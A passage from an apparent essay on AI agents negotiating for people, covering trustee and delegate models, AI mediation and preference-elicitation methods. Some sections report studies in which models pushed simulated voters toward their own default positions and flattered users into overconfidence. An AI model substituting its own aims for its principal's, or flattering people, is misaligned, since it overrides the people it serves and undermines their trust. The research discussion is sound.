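The vote went to whichever outcome had the higher value. With other prompts, the researchers asked for a score for each of six five-year periods, then discounted the later periods by a factor they could vary.

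One of the invented voters was Maria, a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. When it judged her interests, it scored passage at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and failure at 75 and 50. If the short term gets a quarter of the weight, passage wins by 66.25 to 56.25. If it gets three quarters, failure wins by 68.75 to 58.75. The result flips at one half, so whoever sets the weight decides Maria's vote without having asked her how much the long term matters to her.

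On the contested questions, all four models drifted towards their own default positions by 11 to 20 percentage points, measured by how often the votes matched those defaults.

| Model | Predicting the vote | Judging long-term interests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Besides Republicans, poorer voters saw the largest shift. Agreement with the models' defaults rose from 54% to 76% among those earning under $50,000, and from 73% to 78% among those earning over $100,000. Support for restricting carbon emissions, which most experts favour, rose from 75% to nearly 100%.

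Fulay and colleagues read the movement on contested questions as bias, and some of it surely is, since it is hard to see why nearly every voter would personally gain from more immigration. But the models also favoured pensions, public housing and universal healthcare, which may well be good for people with little money. Claude Sonnet opposed a minimum wage increase by default, yet when it judged voters' interests, its support on their behalf rose from 64% to 72%. The experiment cannot separate bias from a correct judgment of someone's finances when both would favour the same policy.

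It also tests only one kind of trustee. The prompts asked about benefit to the voter, so a principle that costs the voter money counts for little. Margaret, another invented Republican, is in poor health and supports her family. GPT-4o predicted that she would oppose a universal pension because she believes in self-reliance, but it scored the pension so much better for her that no choice of weight could produce a "no". A real Margaret might know that the pension would help her and still think it wrong. Her informed preference would then be to vote against it, and she might endorse that vote for the rest of her life.

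Some of the judgments changed with the wording of the question. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini voted to raise tariffs on behalf of 97% of the voters when the proposal was to raise them, and to keep tariffs low on behalf of all of them when the proposal was to keep them low. Claude Haiku supported allowing genetically modified food on behalf of every voter, but with the opposite wording it supported a ban on behalf of 86%. The larger models were more consistent on these questions, but they moved further towards their own defaults than the smaller ones. All four models are now several generations old. No one appears to have repeated the comparison in 2026 with newer models, or with real voters who could say whether they would want a trustee.

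### Paternalism and flattery

Suppose the founder asked for the high price and the agent signed the shared-control deal. A wise trustee might do that, but so might an agent whose developer has an arrangement with the investor, or one that tends towards compromise. In each case the founder sees the same contract and probably reads an equally sensible explanation. The most serious objection to the trustee model is that it makes good service very hard to tell from preference substitution, where the agent acts on its own aims or defaults instead of the principal's preferences.

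Clients of human professionals face a similar problem, but they can get a second opinion from someone who thinks differently. Consulting a second copy of the same model gives much less protection. A widely used model could also push millions of principals in the same direction, whereas a bad human adviser harms only their own clients. Fulay and colleagues warn that trustee-like systems could concentrate decision-making power in the companies that provide them.

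A strict delegate has the opposite weakness. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering model were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants trusted the flattering responses more and were more inclined to use the model again. A founder who had been flattered in this way would go into talks less willing to compromise.

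The delegate model doesn't require flattery, but developers often train models on users' approval. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received higher approval than average. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

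This evidence is a reason not to assume that a satisfied principal has been well served. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) raises a related worry, that people may trust an agent too much if they helped build it. But this doesn't mean the agent should decide for the principal. Sharma and colleagues also think that an AI that substitutes its own value judgments for the user's risks disempowering the user, however good its intentions.

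### Arguing first and obeying afterwards

Pitkin thought both sides of the old debate were partly right. She held that a representative must act in the principal's interest while being responsive to the principal's wishes, and that a lasting conflict between the two is a sign that something has gone wrong. An AI representative could follow this view by arguing with the principal before the talks and obeying once the principal has decided. In Jane Mansbridge's similar idea of "deliberative accountability," principal and agent question each other to find out whether they still agree, and why.

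The agent would tell the founder that the high-price deal lets the investor fire them, ask what they would do if that happened, and recommend giving up some of the valuation. If the founder still wanted the high price, the agent would negotiate for it. The founder then gets the agent's judgment, and if the agent later departs from its instructions, it is plainly at fault. Good lawyers work much this way, and it seems the best default for an AI representative too.

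It works less well if the agent is too persuasive. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that the UK AI Security Institute ran with 2,302 people. After a 20-minute discussion with GPT-4o about health or other personal matters, 75% of participants reported following its advice, but their well-being did not improve. If the founder gives in as easily, the agent will be obeying instructions that it largely wrote itself. Requiring the agent to obey would not protect the founder in that case, and a record of the founder's agreement would make it harder to spot that the agent's judgment had replaced the founder's.

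The arrangement also lets the founder make the mistake. Supporters of the delegate model accept that result, while a convinced trustee would say that the agent has failed at the one moment when its judgment mattered. The founder could partly reconcile the two views by granting the agent authority in advance, for instance by telling it never to trade away control of the board, whatever the founder says on the last night of the talks. But the agent would then have to decide whether a different instruction that night shows the weakness the founder feared or a real change of mind.

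Arguing beforehand also can't settle a term that nobody expected. If the investor asks at the last minute for the right to force a sale of the company after four years, the agent can pause and ask the founder. If the offer expires before the founder can answer, the agent has to guess what the founder would say or judge what would be good for them.

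## The view that people should stay in the negotiation themselves

People who hold the third view of representation think that in many negotiations, principals work out what they want by hearing offers, reasons and other people's needs, so an agent that questions them beforehand may find no settled preferences to take into the talks. For example, when the investor asks for the right to force a sale, a founder who is in the room can ask why. Perhaps the investor's fund has to repay its own backers in four years, and a promise to buy back the shares by then would work just as well. The founder may also picture the sale and find that they mind it less than they expected.

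For example, the freelancer who put 30 points on the fee and 70 on the deadline might learn from the client that the early date matters only because of a trade fair, and that a few sample pages would be enough for it. The freelancer had never thought of splitting the work, and now cares a good deal about which pages come first. The client then mentions that the project will raise money for a hospice, and the freelancer would happily accept a lower fee. Learning about the trade fair added an issue that the original weights didn't cover, and learning about the hospice changed the weights themselves. An agent could have reported both facts and asked about the freelancer's preferences again, but only if it realised that the facts mattered.

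### Preferences made on the spot

The philosopher John Dewey held something like this view. According to *Constructive Alignment*, he thought people form provisional goals as they act, rather than choosing them in advance, and adjust them when they see what happens. Psychologists later found experimental support for the idea. They call a preference "constructed" if a person first forms it while answering a question or discussing a subject.

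The classic evidence comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They showed 173 students pairs of bets like this one:

- **The safe bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. It is worth $3.95 on average.
- **The long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. It is worth $3.94 on average.

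The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning each, and named the lowest price they would accept for it. If both answers came from a preference the students already had, they should also have set the higher price on the bet they chose.

The students chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot. For 127 of the 173 students, this happened every time they chose the safe bet. When students chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the safe bet only about 6% of the time. Random mistakes would have produced both kinds of reversal about equally often.

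Lichtenstein and Slovic thought the students used a different method for each task. Someone naming a price starts with the possible winnings and adjusts downwards, usually by too little, so the $16 largely determines the price. Someone choosing between two bets can compare the odds directly. In another of their experiments, students named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would sell it for, and the reversal rate fell from 83% to 51%.

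Reversals also occurred when 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with one student who had three times in a row chosen a near-certain 400 points over a long shot at 1,600. He finally priced the near-certain bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. An experimenter could therefore sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the bet he preferred, and buy that one back for 400. He would be left with no bet and 150 fewer points, and the experimenter could repeat the trades.

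The researchers interviewed 11 of the 14 students and urged them to resolve their inconsistencies. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so once they understood this trap. The other two refused, insisting their answers reflected how they really felt. Lichtenstein and Slovic later ran an extended replication in Las Vegas, which they described in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972).

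An agent preparing for a negotiation could run into the same problem. It could ask the freelancer to name a price, such as the extra pay that would make up for an early deadline, or to choose between two draft contracts. The two answers may imply different weights for pay and the deadline, and the freelancer may stand by both. Opinions on policy seem to work similarly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites the political scientist John Zaller, who found that people hold a mixture of considerations on a political topic and answer based on whichever ones come to mind.

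However, this evidence supports the third view less than it first seems to. Negotiating in person is another way of drawing out preferences, and it introduces its own distortions. In *Dynamic Valuation*, participants played a student or a financial aid officer and bargained face to face over a loan. They came to like proposals more after offering or accepting them. The aid officers, but not the students, also thought less of proposals that came from the other side. A person who likes a deal more because they suggested it hasn't learned anything about the deal. Supporters of the third view therefore have to show that preferences formed in the talks are better than those formed beforehand.

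### Why discussion might improve preferences

Deliberative democracy offers an argument for people staying in the negotiation themselves. Its supporters value discussion among citizens because it can change minds, not just because it collects opinions before a vote. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas is its best-known theorist. *Deliberation as a condition for meaningful participation in health and healthcare research* summarises his idea of deliberation as a process in which people question one another's claims, ask for reasons and revise their interpretations together. Someone who still holds a preference after this process has at least heard the objections to it.

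The political scientist James Fishkin turned the idea into a method called the deliberative poll. Organisers recruit a representative sample of the public, give them balanced information, run structured discussions, and then measure their opinions again. Fishkin considers the second answer the one worth having because people gave it after thinking about the question. An ordinary pollster might instead treat a change of answer within a weekend as a sign that the first one was unreliable.

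*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to a negotiation. In the early 2000s, the American system for allocating donated kidneys considered how long a patient had waited and how many years of life a transplant would probably add. Critics asked whether this was fair to older people and to urgent cases. Many rounds of consultation between patients, doctors and advocates led to a new formula that weighed ten variables. An interviewer who began by asking patients to trade waiting time against years of life would have had the wrong list of issues.

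The consultation took 20 years. Fishkin describes a "trilemma" in which it is hard to have wide participation, equal influence and serious deliberation at once. A company with 10,000 employees faces the same difficulty if it wants all of them to take part in pay talks.

### Advisers, coaches and mediators

People who hold this view can still use AI, as long as they make the decisions themselves. An AI adviser suggests a move, which the person may ignore. A coach comments on a move the person already has in mind, or helps them put their position into words. A mediator works with all the parties and looks for terms they might accept.

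In an early trial of an AI adviser, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested messages, which the person could send, edit or discard. The person's partner rated the conversation as better, and both people became more willing to let opponents put their case. Neither changed their position on the policy, so an adviser can apparently improve the tone of a discussion without changing what either person wants.

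The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024. Like the mediator in Jarrett and colleagues' experiment, it drafted a group statement from private opinions and revised it after critiques. One language model wrote many drafts, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings in a simulated election and showed the group the highest-ranked drafts. Participants then ranked these drafts themselves and criticised the winner.

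In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the AI mediator on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The human mediators were fellow participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, not professionals. Agreement within each group, measured as the percentage on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

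Other groups read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their level of agreement did not change. This is evidence against the view that hearing other people's reasons is enough to bring the parties closer. Participants moved towards each other when they had a shared draft to criticise, even though they never spoke to each other. The effect may not depend on AI, since Tessler and colleagues saw similar convergence in the rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement.

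People can reach agreement without anyone's preferences improving. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection from the critic Volpe, who points out that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. In a negotiation, a mediator trained to win approval might talk a party out of a demand it was right to make. Tessler and Evans's 2026 paper partly answers this by broadening the goal of common ground to include a statement of what the group agrees on and where it still differs, which the parties then take into a vote or a negotiation.

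Tessler and colleagues think that keeping participants apart may encourage honesty but also removes much of the trust, empathy and reciprocity that people build face to face. Nobody knows yet whether an agreement lasts as well without these qualities. The system also assumes that people state their opinions sincerely, and some might learn to manipulate it. Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI mediation might serve as a first phase in talks between political parties or countries over the wording of a text, with the higher-stakes details left to existing practice.

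They also propose a way to include more people. A thousand residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten. The mediator would look for common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among all 100. No one has shown that this works with real groups of that size. Residents would still have to do a lot, and *Habermolt* (2026) objects that people have only so much attention for reading, writing and returning to a discussion.

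### An experiment on keeping control

*Choose Your Agent* compares an AI adviser and an AI coach with an AI that acts alone. The researchers put 243 people into 81 groups of three. Each group played three bargaining games, one with each kind of AI, in random order. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have long since overtaken. On every turn, participants could ignore the AI and play for themselves.

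The game comes from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Players trade coloured chips. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has a private, randomly drawn value for every other colour. If a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, the first can trade a blue chip for one of the second's green chips. The first then gains $0.30 and the second gains $0.40. Players keep whatever they gain over nine turns.

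In an earlier experiment without AI, groups captured 53.7% of the largest possible gain. The table shows how much each kind of AI changed that figure and what share of participants said they would choose it if they played again.

| AI role | Who makes the move | Change in the group's gains (percentage points) | Would choose it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Participant, after seeing a suggestion | +0.6 | 44% |
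| Coach | Participant, after getting feedback on a plan | +2.6 | 15% |
| Delegate | AI, with no veto | +8.4 | 19% |

The remaining 21% wanted no AI. Participants preferred the adviser by a wide margin, although groups gained most when they had access to the delegate. The delegate's effect is uncertain because it was statistically significant when tested alone (p = 0.033), but not after the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of AI (p = 0.10). The effects of the adviser and coach were too small to distinguish from zero.

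Access to the delegate raised individuals' average by 2.8 percentage points, from 17.9% without AI. About a third of participants never let the delegate make an offer. If only the others benefited, their average gain would be 4.3 points. Neither estimate was statistically significant.

People who didn't use the delegate probably benefited too. In games where it was available, participants who never used it to make an offer averaged 21.8%, slightly more than the 20.1% for those who did. Trades that people proposed by hand created 16% more value in these games than in the games with an adviser. The researchers suggest that the delegate added better offers to the game, which helped everyone. But those who never used it may have been better bargainers. The other players also didn't know that an AI was making some of the offers, and might have been warier if they had.

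The adviser's suggestions were about as good as the delegate's offers, but people didn't always act on them. They asked for advice on 55% of their offers and edited 29% of the suggestions they received, more often to make the trade smaller than larger. With the coach, only about 30% revised an offer after feedback. Time pressure probably made people less likely to use the AI's advice, since it took about ten seconds of a 60-second turn to arrive, while the delegate could act immediately.

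The experiment can't settle whether people should stay in a negotiation, because the researchers fixed the payoffs. Participants knew from the start what each chip was worth to them, so they had nothing to discover about their own wants. The delegate had the same numbers, so it could not misunderstand what they wanted. This makes the study a fair test of who bargains better towards a known goal, and someone selling a used phone for the best price might reasonably take it as a reason to delegate. It is much less relevant to the freelancer, who hasn't yet heard about the hospice and may want something different after hearing about it.

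Fixed payoffs also leave out anything participants wanted besides money. People in this game tend to favour equal swaps, such as one chip for one chip, even when an unequal trade would create more value. A person who scales back a bold offer because it seems greedy loses points but may have wanted the smaller trade. The researchers accept that such caution could benefit people who have to deal with each other again. Similarly, many participants who preferred the adviser said they liked staying in control, which is a mistake only if money is all that should count.

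The researchers suggest a compromise in which the agent prepares each move and carries it out unless the user vetoes it in time. This would keep most of the speed of delegating. But a user who only watches for bad moves may not learn much from the other side, and one who checks every move carefully saves little effort.

### Whether an interview can do the same work

Supporters of AI representatives have a good reply to the argument from constructed preferences. If people form preferences by thinking through a question, they can do so in the intake interview. The agent can explain unfamiliar terms, present the other side's likely case, and ask the freelancer how they would feel about splitting the work. By the end of the interview, the principal would have settled preferences for the agent to take into the talks.

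A citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue provides some evidence for this. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) found that jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion. They attribute much of this early change to private reflection, which they call "deliberation within". But they studied only one jury, and the information phase may have had more effect partly because it came first.

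*Beyond expert users* (2026) describes in more detail what an interviewer could do. People can judge some features of a product, such as price and size, without help, but they need experience or specialist knowledge to judge others. In a study with human participants, the right kind of conversational move "unlocked" preferences about these harder features, though participants differed in which features they found hard. An agent might therefore show the freelancer a sample schedule or explain what an indemnity clause does, and so learn a real preference when a direct question would have produced a guess.

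Others doubt that private reflection can replace argument with people who disagree. Landemore and Mercier defend discussion in *Talking it out with others vs. deliberation within*, claiming that human reasoning is suited to arguing with others. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, who wrote the jury study with Goodin, has since endorsed the view that people reason poorly alone but not in groups. An agent could argue the other side's case in the interview, but it would have to guess what that case was, and it probably would not have guessed the hospice. It might also be too agreeable, as Bergen and Kraus's AI interviewer seems to have been.

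A study could test the reply directly if it used people with real disputes, such as flatmates or freelancers with a contract to sign, and did not assign them payoffs. The researchers would interview everyone in depth and then divide them at random into three groups. The first would negotiate in person, with an AI adviser if they wanted one. The second would send an agent. The third would also send an agent, but would read the other side's reasons during the talks and could revise their instructions.

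The researchers would measure everyone's trade-off weights before the interview, after it, and at the end of the talks. Each time, they would ask people both to price options and to choose between them, so that a reversal between the two methods was not mistaken for a change of mind. If the interview is what changes people's weights, the weights should shift during it and then stay roughly the same, even for people who negotiate in person. If people need to hear the other side, the weights should shift again during the talks, including for those who only read the other side's reasons. If the weights shifted only for those who negotiated in person, taking part would itself be the cause.

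A change in people's weights during the talks could still be self-justification, as it may have been when people in the loan experiment warmed to their own proposals. To check for this, the researchers could return a few months later and show each person several deals, including some from similar disputes, without saying who had negotiated them. If those who negotiated in person had learned what they wanted, their weights at the end of the talks should predict their preferred deal better than their weights after the interview do.

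## How an agent can find out what a person wants

An agent that interviews its principal has to turn the answers into a way to compare deals. Most negotiating software uses a weighted sum, and researchers still use one to test language models. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, each agent has a private weighted sum over the features of a contract, which also determines its reservation value.

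For a deal x that settles n issues, the score, or utility, is

u(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x)

Each v is the deal's rating on one issue, from 0 for the worst outcome under discussion to 1 for the best. Each w is that issue's trade-off weight, and the weights add up to 100. If the freelancer's weights are 30 for the fee and 70 for the deadline, a deal with the fee the client wants and the deadline the freelancer wants scores 30 × 0 + 70 × 1 = 70.

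A weight means little unless everyone knows the range it covers. Suppose the fee will be between $4,000 and $5,000 and the deadline between 28 and 56 days away. The freelancer's 30 points for the fee cover the whole range from $4,000 to $5,000. If the client then says that $3,000 is also possible, the range doubles. If every dollar counts equally, the fee is now worth 60 points on the old scale. Rescaling the weights to add up to 100 gives about 46 for the fee and 54 for the deadline, even though the freelancer's preferences haven't changed. So "How important is the fee to you?" is a poor question unless the person knows which fees are possible.

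### When issues interact

The weighted sum adds the points for each issue separately, so no single weight is right for an issue whose value depends on another. For example, the later deadline is worth 70 points to the freelancer without an assistant, but it may be worth only 20 if the client pays for one, because the work would be finished in time anyway.

An agent can test for this by asking how many extra days would make up for the lower fee, first without the assistant and then with one. If the answer changes, the formula needs an extra term for the combination. Ten issues form 45 pairs, each of which may need its own term, and if each issue has only two possible outcomes, there are 1,024 possible deals.

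*Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-based Utility Models* points out that a user would need too much effort to work out and communicate all these dependencies beforehand. Many of them would also be irrelevant, because they concern deals that the other side would never accept. Similarly, *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) notes that mediators need to know only enough about a party's preferences to find a deal that is close to the best available for everyone. A representative can likewise leave most of its principal's preferences unexplored if it knows roughly which deals the other side might accept.

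### Interviews, choices, trade-offs and records

An open interview is the best way to find out which issues matter to a person. A freelancer who talks freely about the job may mention a trade fair or a sick parent, which no prepared list of questions would have covered. But an interview is a poor way to measure how much weight the person gives each issue. Someone who says "Time matters more to me than money" could weight time and money at 55 and 45, or at 95 and 5.

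The agent can measure weights by asking the person to choose between packages. It could also ask for a package's value directly, but few people can say that a contract is worth 63 points to them. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) recommends comparisons because they demand less of the person, but warns that the answers will still sometimes be inaccurate and inconsistent.

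A single comparison reveals only an order. If the freelancer prefers the low fee with the late deadline to the high fee with the early one, the deadline's weight must be above 50. The agent could next offer the low fee with only 14 extra days, against the high fee with none. If the freelancer still prefers the extra days, half of the deadline's weight is more than the whole of the fee's, so the deadline's weight must be above 67. (This assumes that every extra day counts equally.)

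Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa described a more exact method in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The agent adjusts one issue until two packages feel equally good:

1. The agent describes a package with the $5,000 fee and the early deadline.
2. It describes a second package with the $4,000 fee, and asks how many extra days would make it exactly as good as the first.
3. The freelancer settles on 12 days. The whole fee range is therefore worth as much as 12 of the 28 days in the deadline range.
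4. The fee's weight is 12/28 of the deadline's, and since the two add up to 100, they are 30 and 70.

If the weights were 80 and 20, even the full 28 days would not make up for the lower fee. The agent would then have to adjust the fee, and would find that 28 days are worth $250. The method gives a number from one answer, but it is hard for the person to find the exact point at which they like two packages equally. People who match packages may also reveal different weights from those who choose between them, just as Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers revealed different preferences when they priced bets than when they chose between them.

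Finally, the agent can look at what the person has done before. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for organising seminars that reads the user's old emails to speakers and learns from every edit the user makes to a draft. Emails and edits like these can show an agent how formal someone is with strangers or how long they wait before sending a reminder.

Records are less helpful for trade-offs, because a choice is informative only if the agent knows the alternatives. A freelancer's inbox may hold five contracts with low fees and late deadlines. Perhaps the freelancer likes late deadlines, or nobody offered more money. The inbox also has no record of deals the freelancer turned down by phone.

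People may also object to what an agent infers about them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), 18 regular ChatGPT users judged what a model could infer about them from their past conversations and said who should have access to those inferences. A representative has a particular reason to ask before using them, since it will be talking to someone on the other side of a deal.

### What one answer tells the agent

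People sometimes choose the package that is worse for them, through haste or misunderstanding. A common way to allow for this is the logistic choice rule, which gives the probability that someone chooses package x over package y:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

The probability that the person picks x is one half if the two packages are equally good, and it approaches 1 as x becomes much better than the other. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better package. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is very high they almost always choose the better one.

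Suppose the agent thinks the freelancer's weights are equally likely to be 30 for the fee and 70 for the deadline, or 80 for the fee and 20 for the deadline. It asks whether the freelancer would prefer the late deadline with the low fee or the high fee with the early deadline. These packages are worth 70 and 30 under the first weights, and 20 and 80 under the second. If β is 0.05, the freelancer would choose the late deadline 88% of the time in the first case and 5% of the time in the second.

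The freelancer chooses the late deadline. By Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the probability it gave to each pair of weights by the probability of this answer under them, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

P(30/70 after the answer) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95

One answer has raised the agent's confidence from 50% to 95%. A real agent would consider many more than two possibilities. The method in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights, updates it after each comparison, and stops when it can recommend an option close to the best one.

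The calculation treats every slip as an independent accident, which can make an agent overconfident. It counts the answer to a repeated question as new evidence, although a person who misunderstood the question the first time will probably misunderstand it again. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) reports a version of this problem in a program that works out people's taste in films by having them compare pairs. Because the program allowed for random slips, it sometimes repeated a question. The simulated users always gave the same answer again, so the repeated question provided no new information.

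The rule also needs care when people say they don't mind either way. Keeney and Raiffa were looking for exactly this answer, since it means the two packages are equally good, but the film program ignores it.

### Whether a question is worth asking

Questions take up the principal's time, so the agent needs to know what an answer would be worth. In the freelancer's negotiation, the agent can choose between two deals. Trading the fee for the deadline is worth 70 points if the weights on fee and deadline are 30 and 70, but only 20 if they are 80 and 20. Splitting both issues down the middle is worth 50 points either way.

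Without asking, the agent expects 45 points from the trade, the average of 70 and 20, so it should take the split for 50. If it could ask and be sure of the answer, it would trade in the half of cases where the trade yields 70 and split the issues in the other half. It would then average 60 points, so a perfect answer is worth 10 points.

Now suppose the answer is right only 80% of the time. If it points to the deadline, the trade is worth 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60 on average, and the agent should make it. If it points to the fee, the trade is worth only 30, and the agent should take the split. The two answers are equally likely, so the agent expects 55 points. The question is worth asking only if the time and annoyance it causes the freelancer amount to less than 5 points.

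In general, for a question q with possible answers a,

value of q = Σ P(a) × (best expected score after a) − (best expected score now)

Decision theorists call this the value of information. It differs from information gain, which measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty, even if the answer wouldn't change what the agent does. The table compares the two for the freelancer's negotiation.

| How often the answer is right | Information gain | Expected score after asking | Value of the question |
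|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 60 | 10 points |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 55 | 5 points |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 50 | 0 points |

An answer that is right 60% of the time gives the agent some information, but never enough to make the trade clearly better than the split, so it is useless here.

The most useful question can be about deals that aren't on offer. With β at 0.05, asking the freelancer to choose between the trade and the split is worth about 4.6 points. The earlier comparison between the two extreme packages is worth about 8.1, even though the client would never agree to one of them. The extreme packages are further apart, so the freelancer is less likely to choose the wrong one by mistake.

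The calculation also explains when Forethought's rule for returning to the principal makes sense. Its two tests, importance and confidence, roughly match what makes an answer valuable. But a question can pass both tests and still be useless if the agent would make the same offer whatever the principal said.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models do this calculation. The model estimates how likely each possible preference is, predicts how the user might answer each candidate question, and asks the best question if its value outweighs the burden of asking it. In one task, the model saw a person's five earlier choices of flight and had to predict the sixth. It could first ask about the person's preferences on eight features, such as price and number of stops. In 18 of 20 conditions across four kinds of task, the method did at least as well as the best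 hand-tuned alternative.

The method did worse when questions carried a larger penalty. In a guessing game with the highest penalty per question, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked anything scored 0. An agent with accurate beliefs that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty would not expect to lose by asking, so the loss suggests that the model overestimated how much it would learn. A representative that makes the same mistake would ask a busy principal too many questions, even if its arithmetic were correct.

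### Asking while the talks are under way

Before a negotiation, the agent can only guess which deals the other side would accept. It may spend an hour on a clause that the client never raises. If it waits, the client's offers will show which preferences matter.

In 2015, Baarslag and Gerding, in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, worked out the best order in which to ask. They imagine that Alice's agent is buying software and has three possible deals, here on a 100-point scale:

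- **The first deal** could be worth anything from 0 to 100 to Alice.
- **The second deal** is worth between 40 and 60.
- **The third deal** is worth between 80 and 90, but there is only a 50% chance that the supplier will accept it.

Having no deal is worth 20. The agent can ask Alice what a deal is worth to her, but each question deducts 20 points. It must ask her before proposing or accepting a deal.

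The solution comes from an older puzzle about opening boxes with unknown prizes. The agent gives each deal an index, which is the guaranteed score that would make stopping as good as asking about that deal. It asks about the deal with the highest index first, and stops once it has found a deal worth more than every remaining index. The indices here are about 37, 30 and 32.5, so the agent should start with the first deal, even though it could be worthless. If Alice values that deal at more than 32.5, the agent accepts it. Otherwise, the agent asks about the third deal and proposes that. This plan is worth about 35 points on average after deducting points for the questions, compared with 32.5 for asking only about the third deal and 30 for asking only about the second.

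The agent asks about the uncertain deal first because it can abandon that deal if the answer is disappointing. Alice would lose 20 points for the question but keep her other options. In simulations with 200 negotiation scenarios, the method beat all the simpler rules over a wide range of point deductions per question. When a question deducted more than about 65 points, the best course was to ask nothing and walk away, partly because the agent was not allowed to accept a deal it hadn't asked about.

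*The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag and Kaisers, 2017) removed that restriction by allowing vaguer questions. In its example, an agent sells a household's spare energy to a neighbour. One deal is worth a known amount, say 70 points. The other is equally likely to be worth anything from 50 to 100, and the agent can ask the household whether it is worth more than 75.

Suppose the neighbour would certainly accept either deal. If the agent can't ask, it should offer the uncertain deal, which is worth 75 points on average. If it asks and hears "yes", that deal is worth 87.5 on average. If it hears "no", the uncertain deal is worth only 62.5, so the agent offers the known deal, worth 70. The two answers are equally likely, so asking raises the average to 78.75, a gain of 3.75 points. If the known deal were worth 60, asking would gain nothing, because the agent would offer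 the uncertain deal even after a "no".

The question is also worth less if the neighbour is hard to please. When the neighbour has a 50% chance of accepting each deal, the value falls to about 0.9 points. The answer only affects which deal the agent offers first, and that matters only if the neighbour would have accepted both.

In tests on three standard negotiation scenarios, this method did better at every question penalty than agents that asked questions chosen to halve their uncertainty. Negotiation researchers then turned the problem into a contest. According to *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League*, agents in the 2020 competition began with a partial ranking of the possible deals and were penalized for getting more information. They could question the user and bargain with the opponent at the same time.

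Pan and colleagues found that about half of the gain from consulting the principal came after the opening conversation, which also suggests that asking during the talks helps. But the principal has to give informative answers, since the gain disappeared (−0.3%) when the principal gave only stock replies from the start.

An answer given in the middle of a negotiation can easily become a rule. In an example from Long and colleagues, a speaker asks to give a talk over Zoom, which the assistant's instructions don't cover. The assistant stops and asks the organiser, who says Zoom is allowed. It then adds a rule allowing Zoom for future speakers. The rule saves the organiser from answering the same question again, but the organiser may have agreed only because this speaker was hard to get. Before turning an answer into a rule, an agent should ask whether it applies to other cases.

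### Questions that language models write

The early methods needed someone to list the issues and the possible questions in advance. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) let GPT-4 write the questions. In one of their examples, a user who enjoys tennis articles may follow the professional game or may want to improve their own serve, and a model can ask which.

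In one study, 388 people each had five minutes to convey their preferences about one of three subjects: which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what counts as a valid email address. GPT-4 asked some people open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and made up examples for others to judge. The rest wrote a description of what they wanted or labelled existing examples. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases. Its questions and made-up examples were often more informative than the descriptions and labels, and people found them less effort. They also brought up considerations that participants had not thought of beforehand, which is useful but makes it harder to tell whether GPT-4 was finding preferences or helping to form them.

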